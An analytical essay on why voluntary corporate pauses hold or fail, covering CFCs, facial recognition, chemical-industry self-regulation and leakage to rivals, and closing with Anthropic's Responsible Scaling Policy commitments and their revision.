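Doubling the initial loss to $160 million would extend the pause only from three years to four. Keeping the loss at $80 million instead of letting it shrink would have the same effect. But if the gain stayed at $20 million, the pause would last seven years, even with the loss shrinking as before. These figures depend on the invented growth rates, but a gain that grows by half each year will eventually exceed any fixed penalty.

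The pause could also fail sooner than the table suggests. A company that breaks its word loses, among other things, the trust it would have had later. If everyone expects it to resume in the fourth year anyway, it has less trust to lose by resuming in the third.

Real losses are hard to estimate, but British financial firms provide some evidence. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices reacted when regulators announced that a firm had broken the rules. The damage to reputation was nearly nine times the fine, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. In a VoxEU column of the same title, they report that share prices did not react when the victims did not trade with the firm.

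This is discouraging for pauses, because if a company resumes a dangerous activity, most of the people at risk may be strangers to it, while its customers get a product they wanted and its investors get higher profits. The British study covers regulatory offences between 2001 and 2011 rather than broken promises, so it is only a rough guide. But a company's reputation probably protects a pause much better when breaking it would make customers, investors or employees feel cheated.

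### Ways to raise the loss

A contract can make breaking a promise expensive if someone who wants the pause to last has the right to collect the penalty. The AWS terms are a poor example, because they restrict Amazon's customers and Amazon can rewrite them. A company could also negotiate its way out of a real penalty owed to one organisation, just as Schelling points out that the seller of the house could pay the third person to cancel the bet. This would be harder if the company owed money to hundreds of separate claimants.

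The promise must also be precise enough for people to recognise a breach. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid to Europe said it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to those without them. But it had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it did. Schelling says the promise "suffered from implausibility" as a result. A precise promise can still be so narrow that a company keeps it while continuing most of the activity.

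Outside verification matters because a company's reputation is at stake only if people know both what it promised and what it did. When they can't observe the behaviour, they may have to measure something else in its place. An employer who cannot see how hard a salesman works, for example, pays him a commission on sales. But the measure may not reflect the behaviour. An inspector who counts the computers in a declared data centre will learn nothing about work that the company has moved to another one.

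A clear ending condition makes early resumption an obvious breach. It can also make a promise easier to keep by shortening it. The company in the invented example would keep a three-year pause, but it would break one meant to last until Congress passed a law if that took five years. A condition fails as a safeguard if the company itself decides whether it has been met.

Law is usually the strongest support for a promise to stop, because it adds a penalty that remains when public attention fades. It also reduces the gain from resuming if other companies must obey it. But legislators may never pass the law, or a later government may repeal it or stop enforcing it.

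### Ways to lower the gain

Investing in a substitute can make it less profitable for years for a company to bring back the old product, because the old product would take sales from the new one. This no longer holds if the substitute does not work, or if the company finds that it can sell the two products to different customers. The money already spent on the substitute is mostly a signal that the company expects to stop, since that money is gone whatever the company does next.

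Dismantling the means of production is more drastic. Schelling mentions that two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy its usefulness to make the agreement work. A company could scrap a factory, although it would still have the designs and the people who know how to build another. Scrapping equipment would be especially hard for an AI company, because it can use much of the same computing equipment to train new models and run the ones it already sells. It would have to give up much of its current business as well.

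The table applies all seven devices to the older cases.

| Device | Amazon | IBM | Microsoft | DuPont | Scientists of 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Weak: Amazon can rewrite them | None known: it made the promise in a letter | Weak: Microsoft can rewrite them | None known: it made a public announcement | None: the letter was a request |
| Precise scope | Mixed: names one feature but does not define "police departments" | Weak: "general purpose" has two readings | Fairly strong: covers use "by or for" US police departments | Strong: CFCs are specific chemicals | Strong: lists two types of experiment |
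| Outside verification | Weak: Amazon says it cannot see customers' work | Partial: some government contracts are public | Weak: Microsoft vets customers itself | Partial: producers reported their output | Partial: publishing a deferred experiment would expose it |
| Investment in a substitute | Hardly needed: police paid very little | Hardly needed: revenue was not significant | Not needed: there were no sales to replace | Strong: over $500 million by 1993 | Not needed: other DNA research could continue |
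| Dismantled capacity | None: other customers still use Rekognition | Weak: IBM could still build matching systems in 2023 | None: approved customers still use the service | None at first: it went on making CFCs for years | None: laboratories kept their skills and materials |
| Clear ending condition | Strong for one year, then none | Not applicable: an exit has none | Weak: Microsoft would judge whether a law qualifies | Weak at first: the end of production depended on substitutes | Fairly strong: a meeting was due early in 1975 |
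| Law | None: Congress passed no general law | None: same reason | None: the promise is still waiting for one | Strong: a treaty first, then a ban on production | None: but many depended on federal grants |

DuPont's promise had the strongest support. Its 1988 wording was loose and the company kept its factories running, but investment and law together made reversing course unattractive. The scientists had much less holding them to their promise, but it had to last only seven months. The three technology companies had few effective constraints and hardly needed them, because resuming would have earned them so little.

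### Promises that nobody enforces

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 by creating Responsible Care, a programme that asked companies to manage chemicals more safely. It was not a moratorium, because it didn't ask companies to stop making the chemicals, but it shows how companies behave when they make a public promise and nobody punishes those who ignore it.

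Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes specified what companies had to manage but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. Companies graded their own progress each year. When King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

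King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which plants report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic chemical counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and its branch of the industry.

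Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox compared firms before and after the programme began and found that non-members had sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have cited the industry's progress while contributing less than its share.

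The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement after 1990 was no longer statistically significant, though this method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during those years. The gap in the before-and-after comparison remained statistically significant after the same adjustment.

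Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised two further problems. Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't record. Plants also often made errors when reporting changes in output. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. These errors matter because King and Lenox used the reports to estimate plant size.

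The two economists dealt with the first problem by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at a given plant, such as the circumstances of the firm's other plants. Their published paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their earlier working paper found increases of 7 to 9 percent in a related measure, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

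The same economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A likely explanation for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. Responsible Care may have worked where it helped companies do what was already in their interest.

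The association required outside certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. These results suggest that a lack of checking was not the only problem. Certifiers can confirm that a company follows a code, but if the code sets no limit on pollution, a company can pass and still pollute as much as before.

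The American nuclear industry's programme seems to have worked better. King and Lenox write that the industry's own institute twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The programme also covered fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

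Corporate emissions targets are closer to a moratorium with an end date, because each has a figure and a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. About 61 percent met their targets and 9 percent missed them. The other 31 percent stopped mentioning their targets and never disclosed the results. Some of them had adopted more ambitious goals, but among the firms in this group whose results the researchers could calculate, 63 percent would have missed their targets.

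News organisations covered only 3 of the 88 admitted or measurable failures. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings for the firms that failed, though announcing the targets had improved their media coverage and ratings. The exceptions were FedEx and Kraft Heinz, which had both acknowledged missing their targets. Their shares lost roughly 4 and 6 percent, after allowing for market movements, around the time that articles about the failures appeared. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a company about to break a promise may do better to say nothing.

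Most of the firms met their targets, so firms sometimes keep promises even when there are no sanctions for breaking them. Some may have cared about their targets, and others may have promised cuts that they expected to make anyway. A rival has to decide whether to trust a firm when the firm makes its promise, and at that point outsiders can't easily tell which kind of firm it is.

### When the facts change

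A serious argument against making these promises too rigid is that a company may learn, after committing to a pause, that the danger was imaginary or that stopping causes a worse harm. Schelling himself warned that commitments can trap people in positions that suit nobody. The 1987 chapter version of Telser's *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when it hurts him and "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

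The older cases give this argument some support. The scientists of 1974 would have wasted years if they had promised to wait until someone proved that recombinant DNA was harmless. In 1993, DuPont was right to consider making CFCs for longer because existing equipment still depended on them.

But Machiavelli adds that a prince never lacks a respectable excuse for breaking his word, and a company can always find one too. If a company may revise its promise whenever it judges that circumstances have changed, and nobody counts the revision as a breach, it loses nothing by resuming. In the invented example, the pause would then fail in the first year. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which shows how easily a company can change a policy it controls.

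The objection therefore justifies allowing changes, but it is a poor reason to let the company decide on them alone. DuPont's delay in 1993 was easier to trust because the EPA had asked for it. A company could name an outside body in advance and agree to resume early only with its consent, but the body would have to be financially independent of the company. Another method comes from contract law, where courts usually make a party that breaks a contract pay for the damage rather than force it to perform. A company could likewise agree in advance to pay a large sum if it resumed early. It could then still resume in an emergency, but at a financial cost. The sum would need to grow over time, since a constant penalty becomes easier to pay as the profits from resuming increase.

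Schelling also suggests breaking a large promise into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may fear that the other will cheat, but if they give a little at a time, neither ever risks more than one small payment. A company could similarly pause for three months, publish what it had learned, and decide whether to renew. This would let it respond to new facts without breaking its word. But each promise would cover only three months, so rivals would still have to guess what the company would do in the fourth year.

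## What rivals do when one company stops

When a company renews its pause every three months, its rivals have to decide what to do without knowing how long the pause will last. Even a pause the company keeps for years may achieve nothing if another firm serves the same customers or does the same research.

Rivals can respond in four ways:

- *Following* is stopping too, without any rule that requires it. Most laboratories did this in 1974.
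- *Filling the gap* is taking on the customers or the work that the other company gave up.
- *Waiting* is carrying on as before, without expanding, until it is clearer whether the pause will last and whether customers care.
- *Seeking a common rule* is asking a government or an international body to bind every company, including the one that asks.

The same company may respond in several of these ways in turn. DuPont's European rivals waited, then reluctantly accepted a common rule, then raced DuPont to sell the substitutes.

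### How much a halt achieves

Two numbers determine how far a halt reduces the total amount of an activity:

**Net fall in activity = the stopping company's share × (1 − leakage)**

Suppose a company with 40 percent of a market stops selling. If leakage is 75 percent, its rivals make up three quarters of its lost sales, and total sales fall by only 10 percent. If the company had 4 percent of the market, total sales would fall by 1 percent at the same rate of leakage, and by only 4 percent even if rivals replaced none of its sales.

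Leakage is negative when a rival follows the first company and stops too. If a company with 40 percent of the market stops, a rival with 20 percent stops because of it, and nobody fills either gap, leakage is −50 percent and the market shrinks by 60 percent.

Leakage includes only the sales that rivals gained because of the halt, so measuring it means estimating what they would have sold otherwise. This is hard because none of the older cases has a control group, meaning a similar market in which nobody stopped. The best available evidence usually comes from a rival that faced the same pressures but behaved differently, or from customers whose next supplier is known.

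### A game with two companies

A simple game shows when it is rational for a company to follow a rival's pause. Two companies each choose whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will pause. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival has an even chance of pausing expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from continuing. It will continue, and so will a rival that reasons the same way, although both would prefer to pause together.

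If continuing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the company captures the whole market, then continuing is worth 2 + 3*p*. Pausing would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible. Even a company certain that its rival would pause would choose 5 over 4. If continuing alone pays 3.5, the company would need to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would pause, and at 4 or more, no amount of confidence is enough.

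The order of moves also matters. If one company stops first, visibly and in a way that is hard to reverse, its rival no longer has to guess what the first company will do. In the first version of the game, the rival gets 4 for stopping too and 3 for continuing, so it stops. In the second version, the rival continues, getting 5 and leaving the first company with nothing. Stopping first therefore gets a rival to stop only if the rival already prefers a joint pause to having the market to itself.

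A rule that applies to both companies can solve the problem in the second version. If a government imposes a fine worth 2 on any company that continues, the payoff from continuing is 3 if the rival pauses and 0 if the rival also continues. Pausing is then at least as good as continuing, whatever the rival does.

Real companies rarely have matching payoffs, though. One may be giving up a sideline while its rival would be giving up its entire business.

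### Who kept selling to American police

Three weeks after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements about facial recognition in June 2020, CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) listed five suppliers that intended to keep working with American police: Japan's NEC and Ayonix, Germany's Cognitec, Australia's iOmniscient, and Clearview AI, which searches a database of photographs it has taken from the internet. Ayonix's chief executive called police departments "good customers". Nick Ingelbrecht, a Gartner analyst, said facial recognition was these companies' "bread and butter", so leaving would cost them far more than it cost Amazon or Microsoft.

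As its one concession, Cognitec said it had stopped offering a product that let officers identify suspects in the field, though its website still listed the product.

Ingelbrecht also said that the three big companies were "not very significant players" in the market. A policy associate at Georgetown University's privacy centre said that little-known companies held most of the police contracts (Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*). Nobody has published exact market shares, but Microsoft said it had sold no facial recognition to American police. If the three companies together had held 5 percent of the market, their halts could have cut police use by at most 5 percent even without leakage, and leakage probably made the effect smaller.

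VentureBeat's *NIST benchmarks show facial recognition technology still struggles to identify Black faces* reports that some vendors tried to fill the gap. The later figures show how much police and immigration agencies went on to use the remaining suppliers.

More than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to Clearview's database by early 2020. In 2024 its chief executive said that police had run 2 million searches, twice the total of about a year earlier (Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs* reports that the company was earning only $16 million a year from its continuing contracts in early 2025 and had yet to make a profit. Clearview has little income beyond this sum, which would be negligible to Amazon.

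The federal government has since become a larger customer. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* cites procurement records showing that the immigration agency ICE had spent nearly $4 million on Clearview's facial recognition, partly to identify people it believed had assaulted officers. BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* puts ICE's deal with the company at $10 million, possibly because it counts the contract's full value rather than spending so far. It also reports a one-year, $225,000 contract that the border agency signed in February 2026.

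NEC supplies the matching software for Mobile Fortify, an app that American immigration agents use to scan people's faces with a phone (Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*). ICE had used it 100,000 times in the field by February 2026, according to a Wired report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

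NEC's software also runs the live facial recognition cameras of London's Metropolitan Police. The force credits them with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 (Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025)). Between October 2025 and March 2026, it tried fixed cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon, in south London, and made 173 arrests in 24 operations (Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*). In June 2026, it announced it would also install fixed cameras in the West End (Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026)).

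The French company Idemia and DataWorks Plus together supply the New York police with facial recognition. The department's facial recognition unit received 9,850 requests in 2019, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *New York City Police Department*. In July 2026, police in Ottawa were preparing to give five analysts access to Idemia's system (Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*).

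Adding these figures up would not measure leakage. New York's police have used facial recognition since 2011, and London's chose NEC before June 2020. ICE may never have fallen under Amazon's moratorium, which covers "police departments". The figures do show that demand grew and that suppliers were willing to meet it. A good test would be to find out what each of Amazon's police customers used the following year, but Amazon has not published a list of them.

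### Did IBM lead the others?

The facial recognition announcements of June 2020 can be read in two ways. Meyer and Murray (2020) wrote in *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem* that Microsoft followed Amazon, which followed IBM. *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC, presents all three announcements as coming amid nationwide protests against racist policing. If the protests fully explain the announcements, Amazon and Microsoft might have stopped even if IBM had not.

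The timing suggests that IBM had some influence on the others. If each company had independently picked a random day in the four weeks after George Floyd's death, all three days would have fallen within a four-day span only about 4 percent of the time. But the companies were also following the same news. Democrats in Congress proposed their police reform bill that week, which gave every company with a police product a reason to speak up then.

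The protests probably led Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police in 2020, and IBM's letter probably explains why it did so that Wednesday. Microsoft's timing is easier to explain, because Brad Smith was speaking at a public event the day after Amazon's announcement and could hardly have avoided the subject.

The smaller suppliers offer a rough comparison group. NEC, Clearview and the rest saw the same protests and saw IBM stop, but they kept selling. Executives at several of them told CNN that their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. The most obvious difference between the companies that stopped and those that didn't is how much of their business depended on the product. But the smaller companies were also less well known, and several had their headquarters abroad, where American protests put less pressure on them.

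### Axon's body cameras

Axon, the Taser maker and dominant American supplier of police body cameras, had stopped a year before IBM. In 2019 its outside ethics board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras" and asked the company not to develop face matching products (Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*). Axon agreed. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reports that its chief executive, Rick Smith, said Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time" and that its AI team would continue to evaluate the technology.

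The moratorium had a loose ending condition, since the board had tied deployment to better technology. Government Technology later wrote that Axon had promised to halt development of face matching altogether, which goes further than Smith's statement did. It also wrote that many companies followed Axon's lead in 2020. That is hard to support, because the big technology companies acted a year later, within days of one another, during the protests. Axon may have made their decisions easier to defend, but it is unlikely to have triggered them.

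Axon's halt had a better chance of reducing the activity than Amazon's did. Axon held a large share of the body camera market, and its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, did not fill the gap. Motorola says it can add facial recognition to police body cameras but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, according to the Associated Press story *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* in the Daily Herald. Motorola has not ruled out doing so, which makes its position closer to waiting than to following Axon. Its decision may have had nothing to do with Axon, since Motorola cites its own ethical principles.

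The halt on field use ended on 3 December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial with up to 50 officers. The force called itself the first in the world to test Axon's facial recognition cameras (Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025)). Police used the cameras to look for 6,341 people they had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. The trial ran only in daylight, and officers on patrol did not learn of any matches because staff analysed the results later at the station.

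Axon would not say whose matching software it was using. CBC News later obtained documents showing that the software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Alberta's privacy commissioner had received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial and was still reviewing the project in April 2026.

Rick Smith explained the decision in a 2025 blog post, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. He wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that oversight was clearer. He called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a launch. He argued that facial recognition was "already in the field", and that if anyone should be exploring it, Axon should.

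Any company can use that last argument once its rivals have carried on. Other suppliers' sales also made the trial easier to arrange. Smith chose Edmonton partly for its experience with facial recognition, and the city's police already had a contract with NEC to search mugshots (Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*). Leakage can therefore shorten a pause as well as weaken it, because it makes the activity look normal and the abstaining company look irrelevant.

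It is unclear whether rivals changed Axon's mind. A company waiting for better software would have resumed eventually, and if accuracy has improved as much as Smith says, that alone could explain the decision. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, wants Axon to publish its evaluations so that others can check the improvement. Axon concedes that distance, lighting and camera angle still affect accuracy, and can affect it more for people with darker skin. Friedman and seven other board members resigned in 2022 over a plan for a drone armed with a Taser, so most of the people who set the condition in 2019 may have had no part in deciding whether Axon had met it.

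### What the American aerosol ban did to CFC makers

The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, long before DuPont gave up CFCs. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also passed bans, but most of Europe kept allowing them. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other American makers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. The ban was a law rather than a voluntary moratorium, but it shows that producers can lose market share when they have to stop and their competitors abroad don't.

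The 20 percent figure probably doesn't reflect severe leakage, because a company can lose market share without its rivals selling more. If American makers sold 50 of every 100 tonnes of CFCs and then lost 20 tonnes of aerosol sales at home, their share would drop to 37.5 percent even if European producers sold nothing extra, and world sales would fall by 20 tonnes. European producers were also unlikely to pick up the lost sales. CFCs were cheap but expensive to ship, so companies made them close to their customers, and American deodorant makers had mostly switched to other propellants.

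By the mid-1980s, however, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. Much of that growth would have happened anyway, and it did not come from rivals taking over the American aerosol business.

European companies had the means to follow. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that European aerosols sold in the United States after the ban contained no CFCs, while the industry in Europe was still denying that alternatives were available. In 1987 cosmetic and convenience aerosols still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do. Andersen and several of his co-authors worked on the ozone treaty and are not neutral about the industry, but this comparison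 is hard to explain away. Companies changed the same kind of product only where the law and customers demanded it. The comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of the boycott, because Americans had stopped buying CFC sprays before the ban took effect.

### DuPont and its rivals

The aerosol ban helps explain why DuPont wanted a treaty. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on whether American officials could assure the company that the terms would not give European producers a competitive advantage. In terms of the game, DuPont was trying to reduce what a rival could earn by continuing alone.

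Joseph Steed, the DuPont scientist who had helped change the company's position in 1986, also tried to persuade other producers through their trade association. European producers feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted regulation to profit from it. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one high enough for output to keep growing. Falkner writes that DuPont had single-handedly broken the industry's united front against international limits. Atochem, the main French producer, opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

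The suspicion was reasonable, even though patent counts later made a secret breakthrough look unlikely. When a company calls for a halt, its rivals have to consider that it may expect to gain from one. They can't easily tell a sincere call for restraint from a cynical one, so they may resist both.

Before DuPont announced its phase-out in March 1988, its vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would publicly leave the business first if DuPont didn't act. He wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. A company's expectations about its rivals can therefore speed up its decision to stop as well as delay it.

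The announcement worried some of DuPont's old allies, the refrigerator makers and other big CFC users that had lobbied beside it for more than ten years. They owned or serviced equipment worth billions of dollars that needed CFCs, and they were concerned that supplies would run out. An environmental newsletter ran the story under the headline "DuPont Again Breaks Ranks on CFCs". Rival producers were calmer. Mike Harris of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the largest British chemical company, said it had been "quite clear" that this type of CFC would eventually disappear.

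By then the producers were both cooperating and competing. In late 1987 and early 1988 thirteen of them set up two joint programmes to test whether possible substitutes were toxic or harmful to the environment, which saved each company from repeating the same tests. Some smaller firms also shared research. But DuPont and ICI raced to be the first to make HFC-134a, the chlorine-free refrigerant, on a commercial scale. In 1988 people in the industry did not expect commercial production before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI.

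Customers made this race less risky. Car makers jointly announced that they would use HFC-134a as soon as it was available, although regulators had not finished approving it. Andersen and colleagues say this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it.

The two rivals also chose different products, which changed what each wanted from governments. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, which do some damage to ozone, while developing HFCs. ICI added no HCFC capacity and told its customers and the British government that an early move to HFCs was feasible. Europe, except France, then began arguing for faster limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted. Falkner describes this as a near reversal of roles. Within a few years of resisting DuPont's rule, some of its rivals were asking for a stricter one that would hurt DuPont more than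 themselves.

### How the treaty bound the rest

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They included almost all the countries that made CFCs or used them heavily. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a factory in one of those countries could not simply make CFCs for everyone else. Like the fine in the game, this restriction made continuing alone less profitable.

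Developing countries were the most likely source of leakage. Rich countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, but use elsewhere was growing quickly, and governments there objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. In London in 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They promised to help these countries obtain the new technology but did not force companies to license it, which protected DuPont and the other large producers. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most.

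Revisions extended the Montreal Protocol to HCFCs in 1992 and to HFCs in 2016. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers.

Companies can also cause leakage by moving an activity to their own factories abroad. Electronics companies found that 80 or 90 percent of the ozone-depleting solvents used in Thailand went into goods that they and other multinationals were making for export. They pledged to stop using these solvents overseas within a year of stopping at home. In Vietnam, they discovered that European and Japanese companies were unloading old CFC equipment that other countries had phased out, and a group of multinationals promised not to increase the country's dependence on these chemicals.

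The treaty, new proof that chlorine was destroying Antarctic ozone, the panel report of March 1988 and DuPont's announcement all came within about six months, too close together to show how much of the worldwide phase-out was due to DuPont. Harris's remark suggests that ICI expected CFCs to disappear whatever DuPont did. The evidence that a common rule had an effect is stronger. Most European producers did not follow the United States in the ten years after 1978, when nothing required them to, but they stopped making CFCs once a treaty required it.

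### 3M and the companies that came after it

In May 2000, 3M, the world's dominant producer of PFOS and closely related chemicals, announced that it would stop making them. The chemicals repel water and grease, and 3M used them in Scotchgard fabric protector and sold them for firefighting foam and metal plating. They hardly break down in nature and had turned up in the blood of people across the United States. 3M acted under pressure from the EPA, but no law yet required it to stop. It had mostly stopped production by the end of 2002.

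3M also gave up PFOA, a similar chemical that DuPont had bought from it for decades to make Teflon. DuPont kept using PFOA and started making its own at a plant in North Carolina in 2002. This is the clearest example of leakage in any of the cases, because DuPont was 3M's customer and needed a replacement for the same use. DuPont very probably would not have built the plant at that time if 3M had kept supplying it with PFOA.

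PFOS followed a different course. In the years after 3M left, Chinese companies went from making almost none to making a few hundred tonnes a year by the middle of the decade. But 3M had made more than 3,000 tonnes of PFOS-type chemicals in 2000, so even if all the Chinese growth was a response to 3M's exit, it replaced perhaps a tenth of the lost production. Some of that growth probably met new demand from China's own metal plating industry and would have happened anyway.

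Other chemicals filled a larger part of the gap. 3M brought out a new Scotchgard based on a shorter-chain relative of PFOS, which leaves the body faster but is also very persistent in the environment, and competitors sold fluorinated products of their own. Leakage therefore looks low if we count only PFOS production, and much higher if we count production of all persistent fluorinated chemicals. A company that stops making one version of a product can move its customers to the next version even if no rival steps in.

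Common rules came years later. In 2006, DuPont and seven other companies, including 3M, agreed with the EPA to work towards eliminating PFOA by 2015. In 2009, nine years after 3M's announcement, governments added PFOS to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, but let countries keep using it for several purposes.

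## Pauses that AI companies have promised or carried out

AI companies have promised to stop later if some danger appears, and they have also held back models or training runs that they already had. Holding something back is better evidence of how a company behaves, because it costs money from the first day, while a promise costs nothing until the danger appears. Since July 2026, AI companies have carried out several pauses that no written promise required.

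### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help in building a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each would need. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet their safety requirements. "Scaling" means training models with more data and computing power.

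Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally until adequate safeguards were in place. From the start, it allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic itself would decide whether any of these conditions held.

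Anthropic never announced a pause under this commitment. It probably came closest in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the third level of safeguards (ASL-3). It released the model with those safeguards on 22 May. Eight days earlier, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had stopped requiring ASL-3 to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that this was likelier than theft. That may well be right, but a company will rarely need to pause if it can relax a requirement shortly before having to meet it.

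### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

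Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry than the one it plans to meet on its own. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, it thinks every developer should show that even skilled attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Its own plan is to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers. Under the old policy, falling short of the required safeguards was a reason to stop. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety measures, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

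Appendix A sets out the situations in which Anthropic still promises something because of what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
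| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

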